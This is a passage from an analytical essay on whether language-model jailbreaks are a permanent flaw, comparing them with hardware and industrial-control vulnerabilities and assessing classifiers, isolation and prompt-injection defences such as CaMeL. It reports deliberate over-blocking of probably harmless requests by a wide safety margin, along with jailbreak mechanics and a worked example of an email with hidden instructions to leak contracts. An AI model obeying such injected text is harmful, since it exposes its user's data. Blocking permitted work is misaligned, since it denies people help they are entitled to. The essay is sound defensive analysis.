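In February 2026, AISI developed a new automated attack for models whose internals the attacker cannot see, and CNAS considers it the strongest so far. CNAS reports that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in the next version, GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent, reports that AISI still found universal jailbreaks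 for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. It adds that the jailbreaks held up over long tasks in which the model used software tools.

Fable 5 might be an exception to the pattern, but accounts of it seem to conflict. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that no tester, internal or external, had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for it. Four days earlier, CNAS had reported that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated work within days. CNAS was summarising an AISI statement that Anthropic printed in the system card.

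In that statement, AISI reports that its testers needed a few hours to get the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI does not call the jailbreak universal. Anthropic uses "universal" only for jailbreaks that unblock most or all hacking tasks at once, and Davies similarly uses it for attacks that support harmful projects needing many exchanges with the model. By either definition, AISI had not found a universal jailbreak when Fable 5 came out. The single-question jailbreak might qualify under the looser wording of AISI's trends report, which describes an attack that works across a range of requests.

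So Anthropic's sentence is consistent with AISI's finding, and CNAS's summary is accurate except that it leaves out the word "sometimes". Anthropic's claim is also narrow. AISI was still testing when the model launched, and was modifying the attack in ways it thought might make long tasks work. Anthropic itself wrote, in the same post that reported no universal jailbreak, that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

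These times, which rose from 10 minutes to seven hours and then fell to six, do not establish a trend, because the tests covered different kinds of harm and the attackers' tools improved along with the defences. AISI warns that its hours on Fable 5 do not measure how that model's safeguards compare with others, because the testing was rushed and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Expert testers with a few days have so far got at least part of the way through every set of safeguards AISI has reported on. The tests are much weaker evidence about amateurs, who AISI estimates would take far longer.

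### Fixing one jailbreak and fixing them all

Developers fix particular jailbreaks. Davies describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find attacks, report them and develop fixes. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a mitigation and tests again.

The best-known repair followed the release of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon reported a method that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the American government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the restriction on 30 June. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often than the previous one did.

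The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things, and concluded that the method had not exposed any abilities unique to Fable 5. CNAS, writing while the model was still offline, considered the question unresolved. Either way, one technique that used to work now almost always fails. Anthropic made this fix for all its users within weeks, while owners of Rockwell controllers had no comparable repair.

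Even so, Anthropic's fix differs from an ordinary patch. When a vendor corrects a faulty line of code, the correction removes the flaw, and every attack that depended on it fails every time. Anthropic changed a classifier that runs alongside the model, which then blocked one described technique at a high rate. Similar requests may fail as well, but nobody can tell how far the protection extends without testing them. The model's refusal boundary still has the gaps that made the technique possible.

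Developers can patch individual jailbreaks, at least in the field's loose sense of "patch", but so far nobody has found a way to patch the general susceptibility to them.

Programmers never fix every bug in ordinary software either, yet nobody calls a word processor unpatchable. Anthropic notes in a footnote that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but adds that software flaws are generally more straightforward to find and patch than jailbreaks. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. A programmer who fixes a bug can usually identify the mistake and explain why the correction removes it, while a developer who trains a model against a jailbreak can show only that it succeeds less often. Software engineers can also sometimes eliminate a whole class of flaws, as SQL injection shows, and nobody has done that yet for jailbreaks.

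A second objection is that the existence of a jailbreak doesn't show how hard it is to find, and a safe is still useful even though someone with enough time could drill through it. This is right, and the formal results do little to answer it. Wolf and colleagues come closest, because their proof also gives a practical way to construct the prompt, but they tested it on a 2023 model with no classifiers around it. CNAS thinks all models are vulnerable in principle, but also that developers can harden them enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum. The objection is about how much risk remains, though, not whether the flaw is permanent. If finding a jailbreak takes an attacker a week of expert work, the flaw is still in the model, and the developer still has to decide whether that is enough protection.

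The most serious objection is that developers can retrain a model. If the model is hosted, meaning that people reach it only through its developer's or a provider's servers, a new version can replace the old one everywhere in a day. If someone discovered a training method that made models refuse exactly the requests they should, susceptibility to jailbreaks would become an ordinary flaw awaiting a patch. It is therefore permanent in a weaker sense than a flaw in a chip's boot ROM, which can't be changed after manufacture. But nobody knows which parameter values would eliminate the susceptibility, or how to find them.

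Spectre is probably the permanent hardware flaw most similar to jailbreak susceptibility in hosted models, because both are tied to what makes the component useful. Spectre exploits the speculative execution that makes processors fast, much as jailbreaks exploit a model's ability to respond to almost any text a person can write. Prompt injection is more like the flaw in Modbus, where the receiving device cannot verify who sent a command.

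### Copies that nobody can recall

Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. After releasing one, a developer can publish a better version but cannot change the copies people already have. AISI says that jailbreaks and other weaknesses in these models cannot be patched, because the defender no longer hosts the models.

An attacker who has a copy of a model's parameters hardly needs a jailbreak. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and that whoever runs the model can switch off any classifier that came with it. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI adds that some closed systems with weak defences can be compromised about as quickly as open-weight models, so withholding the parameters protects people only if the developer also builds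 good safeguards.

A downloaded model's susceptibility to jailbreaks is the closest match to a flaw in silicon, and in some respects it is worse. Apple could limit the damage from checkm8 through later software and the Secure Enclave. The developer of a downloaded model can't do the same, because whoever has the file also controls the software and hardware that run it. The flaw can also last longer, since people replace phones as they wear out, while a file can be copied indefinitely.

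A company that runs an open-weight model for its own customers can retrain its copy, put classifiers around it and decide who gets access, much as the developer of a hosted model can. Its customers then use a defended system and may never see the parameters. But these measures do not affect copies that other people download. Whether the flaw can be managed therefore depends on who holds the copy, and some of the people who download an open-weight model want to keep the flaw.

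The developer of a hosted model controls its parameters and can take it offline, as Anthropic did with a model in June, but a business that rents access usually cannot change the model itself. If someone finds a jailbreak, the business has to wait for the developer's fix, as it would with any vendor's product, and protect its own systems in the meantime.

### Describing the flaw and replacing the model

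Engineers can manage a permanent flaw more easily if they can describe it exactly. For checkm8, CERT/CC could list the affected chips and state what an attacker needed. Jailbreaks appear to affect all models, but nobody can list the inputs that will get past a model's safeguards, or define them by a property that a test could check.

Spectre and Rowhammer share this difficulty to some extent, but researchers know their physical causes, and for Rowhammer they can count how often a program activates each row of memory. Nobody has found anything equally simple to count in a conversation. Wolf and colleagues' explanation of jailbreaks, a mixture of good and bad sources, is still a hypothesis.

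There is also no exact standard for what counts as a failure. A request to find the flaws in a piece of software may come from its maintainer or from a thief, and the right answer can be the same for both. The dispute in the Amazon case was partly about this. Anthropic regarded what the researchers obtained as routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked only out of caution, while officials treated it as a breach. Jailbreaks do not yet have an agreed severity scale like the one for software flaws, though Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

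As a result, a developer cannot test a fix the way a plant engineer can test a firewall rule. The developer can only try many attacks and report how many succeeded, as Anthropic did with its figure of over 99%. That figure covers only the attacks someone thought to try.

The other condition is that a replacement without the flaw exists or can be built. Language models do worse here than most of the hardware. Buying a phone with an A12 chip got rid of checkm8, but a customer who moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 still had a model with universal jailbreaks, though OpenAI had mitigated the ones AISI reported. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor, and Anthropic still ships it with safeguards meant to block the same risky exchanges, while allowing some searching for vulnerabilities. A new model may take longer to break than an old one, but an owner who wants to eliminate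 the flaw would have to replace the language model with something else.

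## Compensating controls: filters around the model

Most organisations that know about this flaw will keep using language models, so they need a substitute for the missing patch. Security standards have fairly strict rules about what qualifies as a compensating control. For language models, the main candidate is a classifier.

### What qualifies as a compensating control

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sets out predefined collections of security controls, called baselines, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. US federal agencies start from the baseline that matches their system and adapt it. NIST's glossary defines compensating controls as controls "employed in lieu of the controls in the baselines" that provide "equivalent or comparable protection for a system or organization". The definition does not specify how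 to decide what is comparable.

The payment industry has more exact rules. Businesses that handle card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. A business may use a compensating control only if it has a legitimate and documented technical or business reason for not meeting a requirement as written. O'Connor and Bloomfield, in *All About INFI*, a set of slides from the council, rule out poor planning and the wish to please customers as reasons. Having equipment that cannot be updated is an acceptable reason, and the council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* mentions it as a common case.

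The substitute must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. It must also go "above and beyond" what PCI DSS already demands. For example, a business must encrypt administrators' passwords when sending them over a network, to prevent interception. A business that cannot do this may not count long passwords or account lockouts after failed attempts as a substitute, because PCI DSS already requires both and neither prevents interception.

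The business records all this on a worksheet, including how it tested the control and will maintain it, and an assessor reviews the control every year. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, assessors may not assess a control they helped design or implement.

PCI DSS gives the example of a flaw that attackers can reach over the network and that has no update yet. To compensate, the business would have to divide its internal network into segments, allow only the devices that need the vulnerable connection to reach it, and monitor all traffic to it for attacks.

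IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, rates protection by the kind of threat it can withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, while level 4 covers attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation. A plant sets a target level for each part of its network, and if a component cannot reach that level alone, a "compensating countermeasure" makes up the difference. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* describes these as measures used "in lieu of or in addition to" what the component can do itself.

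Huehn points out in *Terminology in IEC 62443* that the parts of IEC 62443 are inconsistent about whether a component may count this outside help towards its own level. The introduction to the component standard, adopted in Europe as CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), says the aim is for components to reach their level without help. But Huehn quotes a clause in the same standard that covers requirements a component can meet only with outside help. A draft amendment, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), renames this help "supporting measures" and requires the component's documentation to describe them.

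The same ambiguity affects claims about language models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 much stronger safeguards. If Fable 5 resists an attack that Mythos 5 does not, the safeguards around the model account for the difference.

A measure that satisfied all these standards would pass four tests:

1. **Objective:** it serves the same purpose as the remedy it replaces.
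2. **Strength:** it gives comparable protection.
3. **Addition:** it is not an existing measure under a new name.
4. **Review:** its owner documents it, and someone checks regularly that it still works.

The first two are at least implicit in every definition. The third comes from PCI DSS, which also has the strictest rules on review.

### Filters for a flaw that someone has described

A virtual patch is a filter placed in front of a flawed component to block known ways of exploiting it. O'Reilly's *Virtual Patching* traces the term to vendors of intrusion prevention systems, which inspect network traffic and stop attacks in transit. The filter examines each message before it reaches the application, without changing the application's code.

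The *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, describes an add-on for online shops that was open to SQL injection. One field in a web request was supposed to hold a whole number, but the add-on never checked, so an attacker could put a database command there. One possible virtual patch rejects every request in which that field contains anything but digits. Another rejects requests containing a character that appeared in the published attack. OWASP notes that rules of the second kind are usually quicker to write but easier to evade. It also warns against blocking only the exact text from a tester's report, because such a rule has little long-term value.

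The digits-only rule is easy to check, and it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because an attacker cannot write a harmful database command in that field using only digits. OWASP recommends first running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, to make sure that ordinary customers get through. Whoever found the flaw then tests again. The remaining doubts are specific, such as whether a request can reach the application by another route, or whether the filter and the application might parse the same request differently.

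An engineer can protect a PLC in the same way. A filter for Modbus messages could pass the control room's requests to read values and block any instruction that changes a setting, unless it comes from one engineering workstation. The PLC still executes any command that reaches it, but the engineer can list every permitted instruction and test each one.

OWASP regards virtual patches as a way to reduce risk while programmers work on the real fix, and recommends checking periodically whether they are still needed. It accepts partial protection, arguing that halving the exposure in 10 minutes is better than removing it in 48 hours.

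A chatbot's input has no comparable format, and nobody can write a rule that permits only harmless sentences. Blocking a list of known bad phrases is the weaker kind of rule in OWASP's comparison, and a user can reword a sentence in far more ways than an attacker can rewrite a database command. Developers therefore train classifiers to judge what a text means.

### How Anthropic built its classifiers

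Anthropic introduced a system called Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. Its designers first write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The model should help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the chemicals under the tightest international controls. They use these rules to generate artificial examples of harmful and harmless requests and answers, and train the classifiers on them. To change what the classifiers block, they can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

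The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to judge the user's request and another to judge the model's answer. The output classifier could catch a jailbreak that was worded innocently but produced a harmful answer. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without classifiers and 4.4% against a model with them. Anthropic also offered rewards for breaking the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

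Anthropic used these classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. It intended them only to prevent extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent.

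Later testing found two broad types of attack that still worked. Both made harmful content look harmless to a classifier that saw only one side of the conversation. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the request that led to it. Human testers then succeeded less than half as often, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation.

To reduce the computation required, Anthropic arranged the checks in two stages. While a model writes, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. It adds almost no computation, because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, and the two together make the final decision.

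This design saves compute because the larger classifier rarely runs. If it used half as much compute as the model but examined only 2% of exchanges, it would add 1% to the total. A false alarm from the probe only sends the exchange to the larger classifier, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive. The weakness is that the larger classifier never checks an exchange the probe misses.

Anthropic published the new version in January 2026 under the name Constitutional Classifiers++.

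| | First version (2025) | Second version (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Requests and answers separately | Whole exchanges and the model's activations |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One | None at publication |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% more than without it | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The first version refused about one harmless request in 260 and the second about one in 2,000. The second figure comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

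Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the second version and made 198,000 attempts, or almost two a minute, so many of these must have been quick variations or the work of software. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic reports as 0.005 per thousand attempts. An attacker who finds a vulnerability can reuse it, so this rate is not the chance that an attack will succeed. The hours are more informative, and amount to about ten months of full-time work for one person.

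### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Requests about hacking are harder to classify than requests about weapons, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic divides them into four categories for Fable 5:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as breaking into a system to test its security. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A plant engineer who wanted help testing the security of a PLC would fall into this category.
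- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other models can also find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to get through but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging a program or installing patches. The classifiers are not meant to block these but sometimes do.

The safety margin is the set of requests that Anthropic blocks even though it believes they are probably harmless. It overlaps heavily with the low-risk category. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a request falls inside the margin, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8.

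To see how a margin protects against jailbreaks, suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score above 80. A jailbreak disguises a request so that it scores lower. If the classifier blocks everything above 75, a disguise that lowers scores by ten points lets some harmful requests through. If it blocks everything above 40, the same disguise lets through only requests that would have scored between 40 and 50, which are mostly harmless. To get a harmful request through, an attacker would need a disguise that lowers its score by more than 40 points.

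Anthropic therefore distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock only requests near the edge, from narrow ones that unblock a particular harmful behaviour and from universal ones. By the end of June it had classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Both accounts could be true, since Schneier is reporting that a block failed and Anthropic is judging what anyone gained from the failure. But a wide margin makes such reports harder for outsiders to interpret, because minor and serious jailbreaks look alike at first. In both cases the model has answered something that its safeguards should have blocked.

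The margin also causes the model to refuse harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, and ranked second. When the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th. An exam like this exaggerates the effect on ordinary users, who seldom ask graduate-level biology and chemistry questions, but working biologists ask them routinely.

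*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic has since updated the biology classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin because of its greater hacking ability, yet reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Here Anthropic counts as false positives only requests that the classifier "is not intended to block", so harmless requests inside the margin, which Anthropic meant to block, may not be counted. In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had used the same term for any harmless request that the classifiers blocked. The improvement may be real, but customers can't tell from the reported drop how often the classifiers will interrupt them.

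### Retraining after a new jailbreak

Developers can also retrain a classifier on a jailbreak soon after someone discovers it, a practice known as rapid response. Anthropic described the method when it released Opus 4. The company looks for new jailbreaks by rewarding outside testers, running slower analysis of past conversations, and partnering with organisations that track attackers. When it finds one, it generates many similar jailbreaks and trains a new classifier on them.

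A classifier trained only on the reported jailbreak might miss a slight rewording, which is also why OWASP warns against blocking one exact text. Training on hundreds of artificial variations gives the classifier a better chance of recognising a new one.

In June 2026, after Amazon's report, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that almost always blocks the reported technique. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also causes extra false alarms, which affect some programmers who never exploited the weakness.

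The episode was unusually favourable to the defender because the people who found the jailbreak reported it, and the model was offline while Anthropic trained the new classifier. Normally the model stays in use during retraining. If whoever finds a jailbreak keeps it secret, the developer first has to notice it in the traffic, and by then the model may have given out answers that nobody can take back.

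A developer with many reports also has to decide which to handle first. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on four ratings:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
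- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

A jailbreak is informational if its first rating is zero, whatever its other ratings are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when nothing else could, would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

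Anthropic may raise the final level but never lower it. One reason for raising it is that a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model and "will take a long time to patch". The draft therefore accounts for jailbreaks that rapid response cannot deal with. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

### The classifiers against the four tests

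PCI DSS first requires a legitimate reason for not using the normal remedy. Developers have one, since nobody knows how to train a model that refuses exactly the right requests. That reason would not apply to a developer who skipped refusal training to save money and relied on a classifier alone.

Refusal training is supposed to prevent harmful help of every kind, and the classifiers meet that objective only in the fields they cover. The classifiers for Opus 4 dealt with four types of weapon, and the hacking classifiers for Fable 5 leave out fraud and scams, some of which other classifiers handle. Even within its field, the Opus 4 system had a narrower aim than the refusals it backed up, because it tried to stop only universal jailbreaks. That may be a sensible priority, but an assessor could not accept the classifiers as a general substitute for a model that refuses properly.

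The classifiers' strength is the hardest to judge, because there is no model with perfect refusals to compare them with. The security levels in IEC 62443 avoid this problem because they are defined by the kind of attacker a system can resist. Level 2 means resisting people with simple methods, few resources and generic skills, which the classifiers probably do. Level 3 means resisting people with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and relevant expertise. AISI's testers fit that description, and they got part of the way through Fable 5's safeguards within days. By this rough estimate, the classifiers reach level 2 and fall somewhat short of level 3. Nobody has rated them formally, and the standard was written for industrial equipment.

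The classifiers count as a compensating control because they add protection that refusal training and terms of use did not already provide. But a developer cannot use the same control both to meet one requirement and to make up for failing another. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protection for models above a certain level of ability, and Anthropic uses the classifiers to provide it. Anthropic could not also cite them to excuse a weakness elsewhere that the policy tells it to fix, just as a shop that is required to use long passwords cannot offer them in place of encryption.

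Anthropic publishes what its classifiers should block, how it tested them and their drawbacks, which is more than most firewall owners would disclose. But most of the figures come from Anthropic, which built the classifiers, and under PCI DSS someone who helped build a control may not assess it. Outside testers include AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

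PCI DSS requires an annual assessment, which would be far too infrequent for classifiers because a new jailbreak can appear any day and each retraining changes what gets through. A retest also provides less assurance than it does for the digits-only rule, because it covers only the attacks tested.

### A filter with the same kind of flaw

The main objection to these classifiers is that they share the model's weakness, because they are also learned systems that were trained on examples of where to draw the line. A firewall in front of a PLC, by contrast, can check who is sending a command even though the PLC cannot. Anthropic accepts the objection and writes that users can sometimes trick the classifiers.

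A classifier has a much smaller job than the model it protects. The model has to respond usefully to almost anything, while the classifier only has to decide whether an exchange belongs to a few forbidden kinds. Its designers can concentrate their training examples around that boundary and let it block too much near it, whereas a general assistant that did so on every topic would be useless. This helps, but it narrows only the classifier's output, because the classifier still has to read whatever an attacker writes.

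Developers can also update a classifier without retraining the model. Anthropic did this within three weeks in June, responding to a new jailbreak by blocking a little more. If it had needed to retrain Fable 5 itself, it would have had to check that the model could still do everything else. But a developer who responded to every new jailbreak by blocking a little more would end up with a very secure model that few people wanted to use.

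The best argument for adding a classifier is that an attacker must defeat both it and the model with the same text. The text must persuade the model to answer while looking harmless to the classifier, and these aims conflict. Anthropic measured this conflict by testing a model on GPQA Diamond questions using some of the jailbreaks that had beaten the first version of its classifiers. The model's score fell from 74% to as low as 32%, on a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%. An attacker using the most damaging of these jailbreaks would get past the classifier but receive advice from a model that had lost most of its expertise.

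Other jailbreaks in the same tests degraded the model's answers less. Anthropic finds this variation worrying because it suggests attackers could develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability. The value of two systems also depends on how often the same input gets past both.

The probe may help here. Anthropic found that it caught some attacks that the external classifier missed, and that the classifier caught some that the probe missed. Anthropic also argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. AISI raised the danger that a model understands messages its monitor does not. A probe may reduce this danger because it reads the model's activations, which may contain some sign of what a disguised request means if the model has worked it out.

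## Isolation: limiting what a compromised model can do

Isolation limits what can reach a component and what the component can reach, so it can work even when nobody notices an attack, whereas a filter helps only if it recognises one. Industrial plants have relied on isolation for decades, and it is now the main protection security engineers recommend for models that can operate other software.

### Zones, gateways and safety systems

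IEC 62443, a series of industrial standards, calls for owners to divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs. Traffic between zones may pass only through defined links, called conduits, where the owner can control it. A waterworks might put its office computers in one zone, its control room in another and the PLCs that run the pumps in a third. Someone who took over an office computer would then have to break into the control room before they could reach a pump.

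The owner decides how strict each link should be. The link to the PLCs might have an allow-list of commands, like the Modbus filter described earlier. A one-way gateway is stricter, because it sends data through an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The office can see the pressure in the pipes but has no physical way to send anything back, and no software bug can change that. The drawback is that nobody can adjust the plant from the office, and engineers have to bring in updates some other way.

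A separate safety system is there in case all of this fails. It has its own sensors, controller and valves, and shuts the process down when, for example, boiler pressure passes a limit. If it shares nothing with the main PLC, an attacker who controls the PLC can raise the pressure but cannot prevent the shutdown.

### How well isolation holds in plants

The best-known failure of isolation involved Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010. It infected computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had an air gap, meaning that no network connected it to the outside world. Stuxnet most likely crossed the gap on USB drives that people carried in. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges through their Siemens PLCs while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Maintaining a plant occasionally requires files from outside, so even an air gap has a conduit, and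 Natanz did not control its conduit well enough. Few attackers could repeat this, since Stuxnet was probably the work of two governments.

Recent attackers have needed much less skill because the equipment was not isolated. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies, describes attacks on PLCs that their owners had left reachable from the internet. Since at least March 2026, a group linked to Iran has disrupted PLCs in American waterworks, energy companies and local government. The group connected to Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers using the manufacturers' own programming software.

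The attackers changed control programs and the figures on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the altered program kept its ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. This is a good reason to use a separate safety system, since shutdown logic on the same PLC is lost when that PLC is compromised. In a few cases the attacks interrupted operations and cost the victims money.

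CISA's July bulletin on waterworks reports that attackers have changed passwords to lock operators out. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that attackers are using AI tools to write programs that interact with the controllers. Most of that activity was reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

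The official advice is to take PLCs off the internet, put them behind a gateway and firewall, and turn the physical switch on Rockwell controllers to "Run". We can't tell from these cases how well zones and conduits work, because the victims hadn't used them. Plants seldom report attacks that a well-designed network stopped, so nobody knows reliably how often isolation works. The cases show that owners can't count on a protection just because the standard recommends it.

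### Privileges that drop with the reader's source

A model can do more than produce text if its developer gives it tools, which are functions it can call to search a mailbox, make a payment or run a program. A model that works through a task by calling tools is called an agent. An attacker who takes control of an agent through prompt injection can use its tools.

David C therefore advises developers to put more effort into constraining what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model. The constraints should be deterministic, meaning that ordinary code enforces them without relying on any model's judgement. For example, a payment tool could refuse any transfer above £100, no matter what text led the model to request it.

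He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. No company would let a random outsider use its internal tools, so a model reading an outsider's email should not be able to use them either.

For example, an assistant might be able to search its user's mailbox and send, move and delete messages. A stranger emails a question about a product, and the user tells the assistant to answer it using recent emails. The stranger's message also contains hidden text telling the assistant to find unpublished contracts and include them in the reply.

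Without the privilege rule, the assistant has all the user's permissions while it reads the message. If it follows the hidden text, it can find the contracts and send them in the user's name, and the user may see only that a reply went out.

Under the rule, the assistant loses those powers once it opens the message. A stranger can write to the user but cannot search the mailbox or send mail from the user's account, so the assistant can no longer do those two things. It can still summarise the message on the screen. The hidden text might make the summary false, but the contracts stay in the mailbox. The assistant also has to open the message in a fresh conversation, because taking away its tools would not remove private text that it had already read.

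The rule prevents the user's request from being carried out automatically, because the request requires both the stranger's question and access to the mailbox. The user has to find the information and send it, or at least approve each step. Other requests can still be mostly automated. To tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, an ordinary program could identify them by counting whom the user writes to most often, without a model reading a stranger's words. To summarise the state of a project, a program could fetch the relevant emails and pass them to a model without tools. The rule mostly affects requests that combine a stranger's text with the user's permissions, and those are some of the most tedious jobs that people would like to hand over.

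### Six ways to recover some usefulness

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current large language models (LLMs) can give reliable guarantees, so they ask what more limited agents could do safely and describe six designs.

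| Design | How it limits the model | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Outside data cannot affect the model, because it never reads any |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
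| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause its own document to be misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside data | Distort what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which ordinary software then runs | Distort the values that the program handles |
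| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that came before the removal |

Map-reduce gives strong protection when the job suits it. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If one model read every file and also sent the email, instructions hidden in a malicious file could make it send something else. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could still be wrongly classed as an invoice, but it can't affect how the other files are classed.

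Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply several of the designs to an email assistant. They expect that planning in advance would make the assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. For the request to answer a stranger, the plan would be to read the message, search for the answer and send one reply to that address. The hidden text could not make the assistant send a second email or delete anything. It could still influence what the assistant searched for and what went into the reply, so the contracts might leak.

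Asking the user to approve every email would catch many such attacks. Approving each one is a small burden at a desk but a larger one when the user is talking to the assistant through a watch. Even a careful user could miss information that an attacker had hidden in an innocent-looking reply.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") tries to control both an assistant's actions and the data those actions use. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, building on the dual-LLM design that Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

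1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language that fetches the email, obtains Bob's address from it and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only a value in the form of an email address.
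4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in the name. The address came from an untrusted email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user has already approved, it sends the message, and otherwise it can ask the user.

The dual-LLM design alone would have stopped the email from adding steps to the program. But an attacker could have made the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the reminder would have gone there. The labels and the policy check are meant to catch this.

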